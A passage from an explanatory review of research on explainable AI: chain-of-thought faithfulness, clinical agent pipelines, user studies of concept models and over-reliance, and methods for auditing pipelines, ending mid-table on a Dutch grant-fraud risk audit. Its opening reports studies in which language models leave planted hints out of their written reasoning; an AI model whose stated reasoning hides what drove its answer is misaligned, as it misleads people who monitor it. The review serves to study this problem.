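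These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may well differ for newer ones. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem, since a model may leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. They still think written reasoning is useful for communication and for monitoring models, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation without testing it.

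Many researchers treat a model's chain-of-thought reasoning as a true account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025 depend on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are estimates because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

Messages between agents have one advantage over private reasoning, because the receiving agent gets them as input. Yet it may respond to something other than their stated content. Zhu, Gu and colleagues count a deciding agent's preference for longer answers with more jargon as authority bias. This is much like leakage in a concept bottleneck model, since a message labelled "radiology opinion" can affect the decision through its length as well as through the finding it reports.

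### Better guidelines, worse match

Adding steps to a pipeline can make its explanations more convincing but less faithful. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model in two ways to explain a conventional model's estimates of intensive-care patients' risk of dying in hospital. One way used a single prompt, and the other used a four-step pipeline that interpreted the data, applied medical guidelines, considered possible causes and wrote the explanation.

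They compared each explanation with the three features that had most influenced the risk model, according to SHAP. Their measure divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of three features with one in common would score 1/5, or 0.2.

| | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the risk model's main features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
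| Explanation points in the same direction as the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Use of the patient's specific values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The pipeline's explanations were more medically plausible but less faithful to the risk model. In three of the 14 cases, they did not match the direction of the prediction they were meant to explain. The researchers scored plausibility automatically, so the scores are only a proxy for doctors' judgment.

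The study is small, using only the 14 cases for which both explanations and a SHAP analysis were available. The uncertainty ranges for the match with the risk model overlap. Only the difference in guideline use is clear, and it is unsurprising because one of the four steps exists to apply guidelines. The language model was also small, with about 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do better on every measure.

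A stronger language model would still face the same obstacle. Both explainers received the patient's data and the predicted risk, but not how the risk model had used the data. They could only guess which features mattered, and a medically sensible guess may not match the features the risk model relied on. Zhu, Xie and colleagues suggest combining the written explanation with a check against the risk model's feature attributions. It would be simpler to give the language model the attributions and then check that it reports them correctly.

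### Cited, influential and convincing

In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this confusion by testing separately whether the evidence is real, whether it drives the prediction and whether doctors can follow it. Their pipeline, Cedar, reads 18 months of a child's medical record and predicts complications such as high blood pressure at 24 months. Each prediction comes with a table of the values it cites. Cedar predicted better overall than conventional machine learning. For type 2 diabetes, its pooled AUC was 0.815, against 0.700 for the best conventional model. A single prompt to the same language model did about as well as Cedar, so the extra steps seem to have added little accuracy.

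All but 4 of the 70,246 cited values matched the child's record. Invented data was therefore very rare, but a cited value can be accurate without having influenced the decision.

The researchers tested for this by hiding cited values and running the prediction again. Hiding the ten most important cited values moved the prediction by 0.32 on average, while hiding ten values chosen at random moved it by 0.065. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than anything in the transcripts of the medical panels, because it shows that the cited values affect the prediction. The researchers also found that the cited values alone nearly reproduced the full prediction. That is less impressive, because Cedar cited about 29 values per prediction for type 2 diabetes, and a list that long may contain most of the useful information in the record.

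Two specialists in childhood diabetes then read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 predictions, without seeing the predicted probability or what had happened to the child. From this material alone, they reached the same prediction as Cedar in 92.1% and 88.9% of cases. On average, they rated its usefulness 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5.

The researchers deliberately included 31 wrong predictions by Cedar in the sample. On 29 of them, at least one specialist made the same mistake as Cedar, and on 24 both did. Reading Cedar's explanations gave the specialists almost no way to spot an error, but the explanations would have looked like an excellent safeguard if the researchers had reported only the specialists' agreement and ratings.

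This isn't necessarily because the explanations were misleading. Palacios and colleagues found that Cedar mostly predicts that a child's latest condition will continue, and that most of its errors involved changes that nothing in the record predicted. A language model given only the history of the condition in question reached an AUC of 0.79, close to Cedar's result from the whole record. For many children, "the last test was abnormal" would therefore explain most of the prediction. The specialists saw only the parts of the record that Cedar cited, so the study also doesn't show whether they would have caught more errors with the full record.

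### Probabilities instead of prose

Another way to deal with unreliable explanations is to stop asking for them. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, an agent for emergency and intensive care that writes no reasoning. At each step, a model answers a fixed question by giving a probability for every option. A separate controller then applies simple rules, such as carrying out the most probable action or ordering a test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The system records every question, the information available at the time, all the probabilities and the rule applied.

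One patient had abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave an 89% probability to an inflamed gallbladder and 5% to the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot was 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. A reviewer can see both the impossible first diagnosis and the result that corrected it, whereas an explanation written at the end might have mentioned neither.

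Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% of them correctly in a median of 2.2 seconds. Agents that write text, running on three different language models, scored between 86.1% and 91.7% and took more than 90 seconds. Decision2Care was clearly less accurate than the best two of these. More than half of that gap came from a single disease, inflammation of the gallbladder, which it often recorded as gallstones without inflammation. When the researchers replaced its decision model with another, accuracy on that disease rose from 77.7% to 87.8%, so the loss doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of giving up text.

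The log makes it easy to rerun a case with something changed. When Bao and colleagues left out the results for two pancreatic enzymes, accuracy among patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Leaving out the scans or the routine blood tests made no difference. The diagnoses therefore depended on the enzymes, as medical guidelines recommend. Bao and colleagues also report tracing each of the system's four high-confidence errors to one imaging report.

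They also reordered the options, reworded the questions and changed the format of the record. Across 14 such variations, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.1 to +1.3 percentage points. That is reassuring given the experiments in which the position of an answer misled older models, but a stable average could still hide changes in individual diagnoses.

These tests support the claim that a reviewer can find out which results changed a decision. But the probabilities don't explain how the model got from a chest scan to 96%, and that calculation is as opaque as any other neural network's. Removing results also raises the same question of validity as deleting the baker's overdrawn days, because a record of suspected pancreatitis would normally include an enzyme test.

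Decision2Care produces its running list of possible diagnoses through a separate query after each action, and the answer has no effect on what the system does next. The list is therefore a second reading of the same information rather than a step towards the final diagnosis. At the end of the work-up, the correct disease was at the top of the list in 93.3% of runs, but the final diagnosis was correct in only 86.5%. In at least 6.8% of runs, then, the list ranked the correct disease first but the final diagnosis was wrong. A doctor who took the list for the system's reasoning would have misunderstood those cases.

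The researchers did the tracing themselves, and they present the results as grounds for prospective trials. Such a trial would have to show that a hospital's own reviewers can find the cause of an error from the log, which is long because the system answers an average of 233 questions per patient.

Hospitals could run the same kind of test on agents that write text. Leaving out each of a patient's twenty test results in turn would take Decision2Care about 44 seconds. The text-writing agents would need just over half an hour and, at the prices Bao and colleagues list, between $0.75 and $3. That is too slow for an emergency but cheap enough for a review of a missed diagnosis. The reviewers could then compare the results that changed the diagnosis when left out with the ones the agents had cited.

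## Do people decide better when they can inspect the parts?

Reviewers investigating a missed diagnosis have time to rerun the case, but a doctor or loan officer has to notice a bad recommendation before acting on it. These users need appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance.

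Overall accuracy doesn't show how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. Suppose a system gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets 80 right. A colleague who follows 70 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 bad ones also gets 80 right. An officer's trust in the system, her understanding of it and the effort it takes to use it can also change while her decisions stay the same, so a study can't use one of these as a measure of the others.

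### Suspicious emails and similar sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 705 people. The experiments used concept bottleneck models, whose concepts researchers can show or hide without changing the model.

In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was fairly familiar, but some of the six concepts, such as "operational tone", were open to interpretation. In the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The birds were less familiar, but anyone could look for a concept such as "striped chest".

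Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions. One group had no help, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third also saw six boxes, coloured blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the rest. The fourth group could also click the boxes to override them and see whether the answer changed. The model classified eight of the ten items correctly, and participants never learned whether their own answers were right.

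| Help | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer, concepts and overrides | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three groups with help did significantly better than the unaided group, but they did not differ significantly from one another. On the birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. Neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer, so the result does not prove that the concepts helped.

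Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models can help people more than an opaque system does, but the overall scores in the full samples don't establish this. The scores also show that participants added little to the model's performance, since a participant who copied its answer every time would have scored 80%.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The strongest evidence for showing people the parts comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the model's concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but 13 percentage points would matter to a bank or hospital. The overall score barely changed because the model was wrong about only two in ten emails.

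The pattern is different for the birds. Bogani and colleagues report accuracy for the birds the model got right, but most of the figures for those it got wrong are approximate because they have to be worked out from rounded averages.

| Help on the bird task | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Model's answer | 85% | about 55% |
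| Answer and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer, concepts and overrides | 89% | 60% |

Here the concepts seem to have made people more willing to follow good advice without helping them resist bad advice. The unaided group did best on the cases the model got wrong, presumably because they were not shown its wrong answers. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, so the table is stronger evidence that help is useful when the model is right than that it is harmful when the model is wrong.

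Bogani and colleagues say that concept models are more likely to help when the task is hard and the concepts are objective. The email result doesn't fit this well, because seeing the concepts helped people catch errors in the familiar task, where the concepts were vaguer. Perhaps participants knew enough about emails to notice that the model had missed something. In a test on 1,000 emails, it detected only 7% of requests to open an attachment and 24% of requests for a reply, so a grey box for either was weak evidence that the request was absent.

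The screen also didn't show how strongly the model had detected each feature, though its answer depended partly on those strengths. Participants were warned in the instructions that the same combination of boxes could therefore lead to different answers. They were in much the same position as a doctor who sees "lesion present" for two patients and gets two different diagnoses.

Both tasks were simpler than real work. The researchers removed the senders' addresses from the emails, since a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. They also chose bird photographs in which all six features were clearly visible. These choices made sense for testing concepts, but an office worker with a real email would look at the address first.

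### The people who never clicked

About a third of the people who could override the concepts never did so (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the birds). As a group, participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. On the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those that it had right. On the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

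In the bird task, when Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 people who never clicked, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly better, though again only barely, than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. Excluding inactive people from the email task made no such difference.

The result for active users has a self-selection problem, because participants chose whether to click and those who did may have been more careful. The averages imply that the people who never clicked scored about 77%. Suppose that the boxes had no effect, and that in every group 65% of people were careful and scored 86% while the rest scored 77%. Every group would average 83%. If the researchers removed the careless people from only the group with boxes, its average would rise to 86% while the others stayed at 83%, and the boxes would appear to have raised accuracy by three points.

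Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy on the emails. This gives their view some support, but careful people may have a bigger advantage when examining an unfamiliar bird than when reading an email, so the email task can't rule out the problem as the full explanation.

Participants were also right more often about birds for which they had changed at least one concept (88%) than about the others (79%). This doesn't show that changing concepts helped either, because someone who has already noticed a striped chest that the model missed has a reason to make the change and may have been about to answer correctly anyway. The fair comparison includes everyone assigned to each group. Participants who could override concepts were right 83% of the time, and those who saw only the answer were right 79%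 of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help. These people may have overlooked the checks because their screens normally had no text from the model to read. If the exclusions left the unaided group unusually attentive, the experiment would understate the value of help. To make up for the exclusions, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random, but they report the same results for the first 400 people alone.

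### Dermatologists and blackjack players

The participants in these experiments were members of the public. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also tested experts in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten pictures and decided whether each picture showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless kind of growth. They all saw the model's answer and its concepts, and could override the concepts with sliders.

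The model was right about 70% of the pictures, and the doctors were right about 78%. The seven doctors who used the sliders scored 78.6%, and the five who didn't scored 78.0%. The study had no group without AI and no group that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the concepts, or even the model, helped the doctors.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. They divided the players into eight groups of 13, four with an accurate model and four with a less accurate one. Within each set of four, the groups saw different amounts of explanation. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide. Players who saw the model's concepts made significantly better moves than those who saw only its advice. However, the p-value of 0.042 came from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an improvement.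 A two-tailed test would give about 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Players who overrode concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Bogani and colleagues criticise the study for its small groups and for having no group that played without help. Each player played one game without the model, but it was always the first, so any later improvement may have come from practice.

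The experiments also suggest that overrides help less in practice than in simulation. When Koh and colleagues simulated overrides by replacing wrong concepts with right ones, their models became much more accurate. Real people's overrides also mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they generally did not improve the model's answers, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models and the people weighted the concepts differently. Many users were also experimenting. The researchers classified 45 of the doctors' 93 overrides as attempts to explore the model or as uncertain adjustments, and only 14 of the 93 changed its answer.

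### When the model agrees with the user

Furby and colleagues treat agreement between the user and the model as a sign of trust. In the blackjack games, players agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves where they had overridden a concept and on 77.1% of the others. The researchers conclude that overrides bring people and models into closer alignment.

This result is hard to interpret because a player counted as agreeing with the model if her move matched either its original advice or its advice after any override. A player who wanted another card could move the sliders until the model recommended one, and she would be counted as agreeing. If only the original advice counts, agreement was 76.7% with overrides, almost the same as without them. The overrides may well have changed the model's advice to match what players already wanted to do.

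The doctors agreed with the model's first answer on 65.6% of the pictures where they overrode a concept and 81.8% of the rest. Furby and colleagues suggest that overrides helped the doctors match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. But a doctor can agree with a model at the right rate but on the wrong cases. If the model is right about seven of ten pictures, she could accept its three wrong answers and reject three of its right ones. She would then agree with it 70% of the time and get only four diagnoses right.

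### Readable models and missed mistakes

A person may understand a model better and still be worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models behaved identically but differed in how many facts they used and whether participants could see how they worked.

People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at detecting and correcting the mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

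This is strong evidence about readability, because the researchers planned the analysis in advance and the models made the same predictions whether or not people could see inside them. It can be consistent with the pneumonia example, in which a doctor could spot the dangerous effect of asthma by reading the model's curves, because that doctor would review the whole model before anyone used it, while the participants judged predictions one by one. A loan officer checking that a point score adds up to 4 may be less likely to ask whether the nineteen overdrawn days were recorded correctly.

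### Does an explanation add anything to the advice?

Many clinical studies compare unaided doctors with doctors who have both a recommendation and an explanation, so any improvement could come entirely from the recommendation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that separated the two. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction.

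| Help | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Prediction | 87.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 88.5% |

Seeing the prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the explanation produced only about seven more correct readings out of 875, which was not a significant gain. Because the explanation always came last, even that small gain could have come from looking at the scan again. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

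Other clinical studies found that explanations changed how doctors felt more than what they decided. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical decision support. In the largest, 116 clinicians used heat maps to help diagnose melanoma. The maps increased their confidence and trust but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In a cardiology study, explanations also raised doctors' confidence without changing their decisions. Doctors who become more confident without becoming more accurate could be less willing to question a wrong answer.

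In one of the more encouraging studies, researchers gave radiologists either a good or a poor model, with or without explanations. Radiologists given the good model learned more when it came with explanations. Those given the poor model learned things that were false, but explanations reduced this effect. Explanations may therefore improve radiologists' later diagnoses, even when they don't help with the current case.

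A study can overstate the benefit of explanations if its system never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants saw only correct advice. Anything that persuaded them to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy, including an explanation with no connection to the model. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have made their performance worse.

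People often find explanations persuasive whether or not the advice is right. The specialists who read the evidence from Cedar, the diabetes pipeline, mostly repeated its mistakes. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

### Evidence without a recommendation

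Le and colleagues tested a way to reduce this effect, which was to show the evidence and hide the recommendation. Their participants decided whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how far each feature of the house supported each price:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses in this price range with the feature ÷ share of other houses with it)

For example, suppose 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses are very well built. Good construction then counts as log(3), or +1.10, towards a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of others are more than 80 years old, being that old counts as log(0.25), or −1.39. An old, well-built house has a total of −0.29, which is slight evidence against a high price.

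One group saw the system's recommendation and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without a recommendation. Participants divided 100 points among the prices to show how likely they thought each one was, so the researchers could penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

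People who saw evidence for every price made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation or those who saw evidence for a single hidden prediction. They over-relied on the system less than the recommendation group, although they were slightly more likely to depart from a correct prediction. They under-relied less than the group that saw evidence for a hidden prediction. Their written reasons also referred more to the evidence and less to what they already knew about houses.

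This result is promising for modular systems, since a pipeline can easily show its intermediate outputs and withhold the final recommendation. The baker's bank could show its officer how the facts bear on a full loan, a smaller loan and a refusal, and let her decide. But the participants were members of the public judging house prices from six features. A loan officer with forty applications to read might find it harder than they did to work without a recommendation.

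### Trust in one module and not in another

Users of a pipeline have to decide whether to trust each of several outputs. In *Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Leist, Profitlich and colleagues interviewed 11 ophthalmologists who had tried a modular system for treating two eye diseases. One module outlined fluid and tissue layers on a retinal scan, another recommended treatment, and a third forecast how well the patient would see over the next year.

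The doctors liked the system, giving it 81.75 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They trusted a module less the further its output was from its input. A doctor can compare an outline on a scan with the scan itself at a glance. A treatment recommendation is further from its input, and a forecast is further still.

By this measure, the doctors trusted the neural network that produced the outlines more than the treatment module, the only one with readable rules. The network's accuracy was modest, while the treatment module used if-then rules based on clinical guidelines. The researchers hadn't told the doctors how the treatment module worked. Even so, the result suggests that doctors care more about whether they can check an output than about whether its computation is readable in principle. With 11 doctors and three quite different tasks, the study can't show what would have happened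 if the doctors had seen the rules.

Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference in overall trust between people who saw concepts and those who saw only the answer. However, participants who used the overrides rated the model lower on its ability to outperform a novice. Their lower ratings may be reasonable, since the model was wrong on about a fifth of the items and these participants had looked at it more closely.

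In a further analysis of the bird task, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed less willing to follow a correct answer when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could correct the concepts did not seem to react this way. The difference between the groups was significant, but the effect within each group was not, so this is only a hint that visible errors in a pipeline's parts can make people trust it less even when its answer is right.

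### Favourable ratings and extra work

Of the 31 evaluations of explanations that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, 20 found that users had positive attitudes towards the system, 11 found neutral attitudes and none found negative ones. The studies were mostly small, with a median of about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more.

Ratings can also fail to reflect what people are asked to rate. Furby and colleagues asked their blackjack players to rate the quality of the model's explanations. Players who had the accurate model but no explanations gave a score of 0.74 out of 1, while the highest score from any group with explanations was 0.78.

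Gambetti and colleagues describe a neurology study in which doctors considered decision trees the most explainable of several formats, but higher explainability ratings correlated with worse performance. Doctors who were struggling may have been more grateful for an explanation. Even so, the correlation is a good reason not to use such ratings to measure how well people decide.

Studies of understanding often depend on users' reports too. In *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had 30 healthcare professionals use a system that combined charts with a chatbot. They report that the conversations helped the professionals understand the risk assessments, and that citing scientific evidence encouraged them to evaluate the assessments critically. The study assessed how understandable, useful, actionable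 and trustworthy the system seemed. This is useful to a designer, but it doesn't show whether a nurse would catch a wrong risk estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants had to predict the model's output, which is a better test of understanding. Even those who did well at it were no better at using the model.

Gambetti and colleagues conclude that explanations frequently increase cognitive load, the mental effort that a task requires. In one study, less experienced clinicians found it demanding to compare heat maps for different diagnoses. In another, 12 radiographers preferred a plain yes-or-no answer to heat maps, which often led them to disagree with the system. Whether that disagreement helped or harmed their decisions would depend on whether the system was right.

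In concept models, a short list of concepts is easier for people to check but tends to make leakage worse. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to keep the task manageable, whereas Koh and colleagues used 112 for their bird photographs. Furby and colleagues cite research in which people preferred to see no more than 32.

### Whom the experiments leave out

Most research on explanations involves no users. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported one. This percentage may be somewhat too low, because some papers may use such keywords without claiming to help anyone, and the search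 may have missed studies that describe their participants in other words. Even if the true number were five times as high, more than 96% of the papers would have no such study.

Participants in these studies nearly always act as the decision-maker. Bogani's participants judged the emails and birds, Furby's chose the diagnosis or the move, and the evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed concentrated on clinicians. Gambetti and colleagues call the absence of patients a research gap and recommend including them.

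The findings don't apply to patients or loan applicants, who have a different task. An applicant might catch errors in her record that the loan officer would miss, but she might also give up on a screen that the officer finds easy to use.

Unlike the participants, auditors can also compare thousands of cases and take as long as they need, so the information overload that seems to have troubled Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants may be much less of a problem for them. So far, the evidence that openness helps outsiders comes mainly from individual cases, such as those of the journalists who examined Amsterdam's welfare model and the liver patient who used an online calculator to discover the effect of age. Neither case had a comparison group, so neither can show how often others with the same access would have found the fault.

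## How can an auditor test a claim of transparency?

The liver patient and the Amsterdam journalists found faults by testing a system from the outside. An auditor with a plan can do better, because she can rerun a pipeline thousands of times and change one thing each time. Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the baker's bank, which claims that its four modules make its lending transparent.

### Write a claim that could turn out false

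She can't test the bank's claim until it names a person, the information that person needs and a result that would count against the bank. Public bodies can be just as vague. Allen and colleagues write that Britain introduced its national liver scheme partly "to increase transparency" in how it offers livers, which doesn't specify what to measure. "Patients can find out how their age affects their score" would be a better claim because it could turn out to be false. The patient who learned this only from an online calculator would be evidence against it.

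For the bank, the auditor might write: "In at least 95% of cases where the bank offers less than an applicant asked for, the main reason on the officer's screen is the fact that most lowered the applicant's estimated chance of repayment." The baker's case would count as a failure, because the screen listed her late payments as the main reason when her overdrawn days had lowered the estimate far more. The auditor should set the 95% threshold before she sees any results, or she may choose one that the bank just passes. If the bank also claims that its officers make better decisions, the auditor needs to test that in an experiment with officers.

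### Trace each value, then change it

The auditor next reads the code to see which later steps use each module's output. If the code only displays a value on the screen, that value can't affect the offer, however sensible it looks.

Tracing shows that a value could matter but not how much. For that she needs an intervention test, in which she replaces a module's output, reruns the rest of the pipeline and compares the recommendations:

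effect of a module = average of |recommendation after replacement − original recommendation|

The bars mean that she ignores the direction of each change, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

In a simpler, invented pipeline, the modules report an applicant's overdrawn days, her monthly income according to her bank statements, her income according to her tax return, and a "stability score". The bank offers €10,000 if she has fewer than ten overdrawn days and at least one income figure is €2,000 or more. Otherwise it offers €6,000. Applicants A and B have few overdrawn days and good incomes. C has a good income but twenty overdrawn days, and D has few overdrawn days but earns €1,800. The auditor replaces their values with 15 overdrawn days, an income of €1,500 and a low stability score.

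| Output replaced | A | B | C | D | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | – |
| Overdrawn days | €6,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €2,000 |
| Income from statements | €10,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €0 |
| Income from tax return | €10,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €0 |
| Both incomes | €6,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €2,000 |
| Stability score | €10,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 | €0 |

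Replacing the stability score has no effect because nothing uses it. Replacing either income module's output alone has no effect because the other module backs it up, so an auditor who replaced one output at a time would wrongly report that the bank ignores income. She can't try every combination in a large system, since 25 modules have more than 33 million combinations, but she can trace the code to see which modules could stand in for each other.

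A module may also show no effect in a test because it rarely changes the outcome, as might well be true of a fraud check. If the auditor replaces the module's output in 300 randomly chosen cases and no offer changes, the module could still matter in up to about 1% of cases (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases).

The result also depends on the replacement value. If she had entered 3 overdrawn days instead of 15, only C's offer would have changed, and the effect would have been €1,000. She therefore has to report the value she entered. Values from other real applicants are usually better than invented ones, although they can still produce an unlikely combination of facts.

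This test is worth running even on readable models. Supporters of the liver scheme had cited its estimate of survival after a transplant as the main reason to adopt it. According to Narayanan and colleagues, apparently no one reported for a decade that this estimate barely affects the ranking, although simulations from before the launch showed clear signs of it. An auditor could have found this by giving every patient the same post-transplant estimate and checking how much the ranking changed.

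### Twenty-five modules with impressive names

*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this procedure to an openly available program that connects a language model to 25 other modules. The modules have names from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning", and the documentation presents those names as capabilities.

The researchers asked four questions about each module. What does it compute? Is that a real algorithm or something lesser, such as a table of fixed rules? Does the resulting value reach any output? What side effects does it have? They counted a value as reaching an output only if it could change what the program did or returned.

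In 18 of the 25 modules, the value never reached any output. Four more modules supplied only decoration, such as a text prefix. The other three were partial cases. One made a real call to the language model but also calculated seven results that nothing read.

Some of the idle modules would pass an ordinary test of whether they run. The "global workspace" was supposed to respond to what other modules contained, but it produced the same score, 0.3867, for 200 different contents. Checking for side effects also showed that a memory module reset the random number generator shared by the whole program, which changed the random choices of unrelated modules. No diagram would show this link. With a similar fault in a lending pipeline, an unrelated module could change an applicant's offer.

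The researchers then wrote down 61 predictions and ran 12 intervention experiments, 11 on this program and one on a second system. The results confirmed 53 predictions, partly confirmed two and contradicted five. The remaining prediction was worded too ambiguously to settle. No experiment overturned a verdict the researchers had reached by reading the code, which is more informative than the 87% confirmation rate. That rate doesn't measure the audit method's accuracy, because the researchers had read the code before making their predictions and say that most of the findings are visible there.

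They also repaired two modules to check that the audit could tell a broken connection from a missing mechanism. As shipped, the planning module couldn't solve the example in its documentation, and it completed 1 of 36 test tasks, a success rate of 0.028. Four repairs raised the rate to 0.639, and a fifth raised it to 1.000. The researchers had predicted that the first four repairs would be enough, which was one of their five failed predictions. The causal reasoning module did no better than chance at telling cause from effect, and they concluded that it needed rewriting from scratch.

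The second system includes a module that measures how strongly the parts of a network depend on one another. Its safeguard against random noise worked when tested in isolation. In the complete system, a lookup table lacked an entry, so the program skipped the safeguard and the module reported structure in pure noise. Testing the module alone would not have revealed this failure.

The evidence has serious limits. It comes from one open repository, which the researchers don't name, and a single module of another system, so the figure of 18 idle modules in 25 can't be used to estimate the share elsewhere. Language-model agents did the first reading of the code, and nobody tested whether a second set of agents would reach the same verdicts. The experiments covered only 11 of the 25 modules. The researchers wrote the 36 planning tasks themselves and revised the predictions for one experiment twice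 after pilot runs. They also didn't study a high-stakes deployment, where developers may test software much more thoroughly.

### Check the labels, then the records

A module's output can affect the recommendation and still be inaccurate. At the baker's bank, the auditor asks people who haven't seen the module's output to count the late payments and overdrawn days in a sample of account statements, then compares their counts with the module's. She also checks the module's output for leakage, as she would with a concept bottleneck model.

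The auditor then picks past decisions at random and tries to rebuild them from the bank's records. She needs every module's version, input and output, the weights in use at the time of the decision, and the officer's final decision. If the recorded inputs produce a recommended offer of €10,000 but the records show €6,000, something outside the records affected the result.

Auditing a pipeline of language-model agents requires longer records. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating such agents, records the user's request, the prompt the model received, the tools it selected, what it sent to them and what they returned. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the auditor has to reuse the recorded answers or repeat each run many times.

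The checks in *AgentAudit* use only these records, so they can't disturb the system. But an auditor can't tell from records alone what would have happened if a module had reported something else. Even the module that always gave 0.3867 could have left a complete log.

The auditor should repeat her tests for different groups of people, because an average can hide a large effect on a few of them. If a module changes the offer by €3,000 for 100 customers and doesn't change it for the other 900, its average effect is only €300. She also has to repeat the tests after every update, since a correct repair to one module can make the whole pipeline worse.

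### The Dutch student grants

Auditors have separately examined the stages of at least one deployed public system. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students with a grant for living away from their parents really lived elsewhere. A simple rule gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), five employees then narrowed tens of thousands of potential files to about 1,000 selected for investigation, using facts such as the size of the home and the number of people registered there. Inspectors visited those addresses.

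Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) studied the scoring stage in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. They had no data on individual students' migration background, so they used an algorithm to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups, based only on the facts in the rule, and then estimated each group's background from national statistics.

| Group | Marked as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
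|---|---|---|
| Mainly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |

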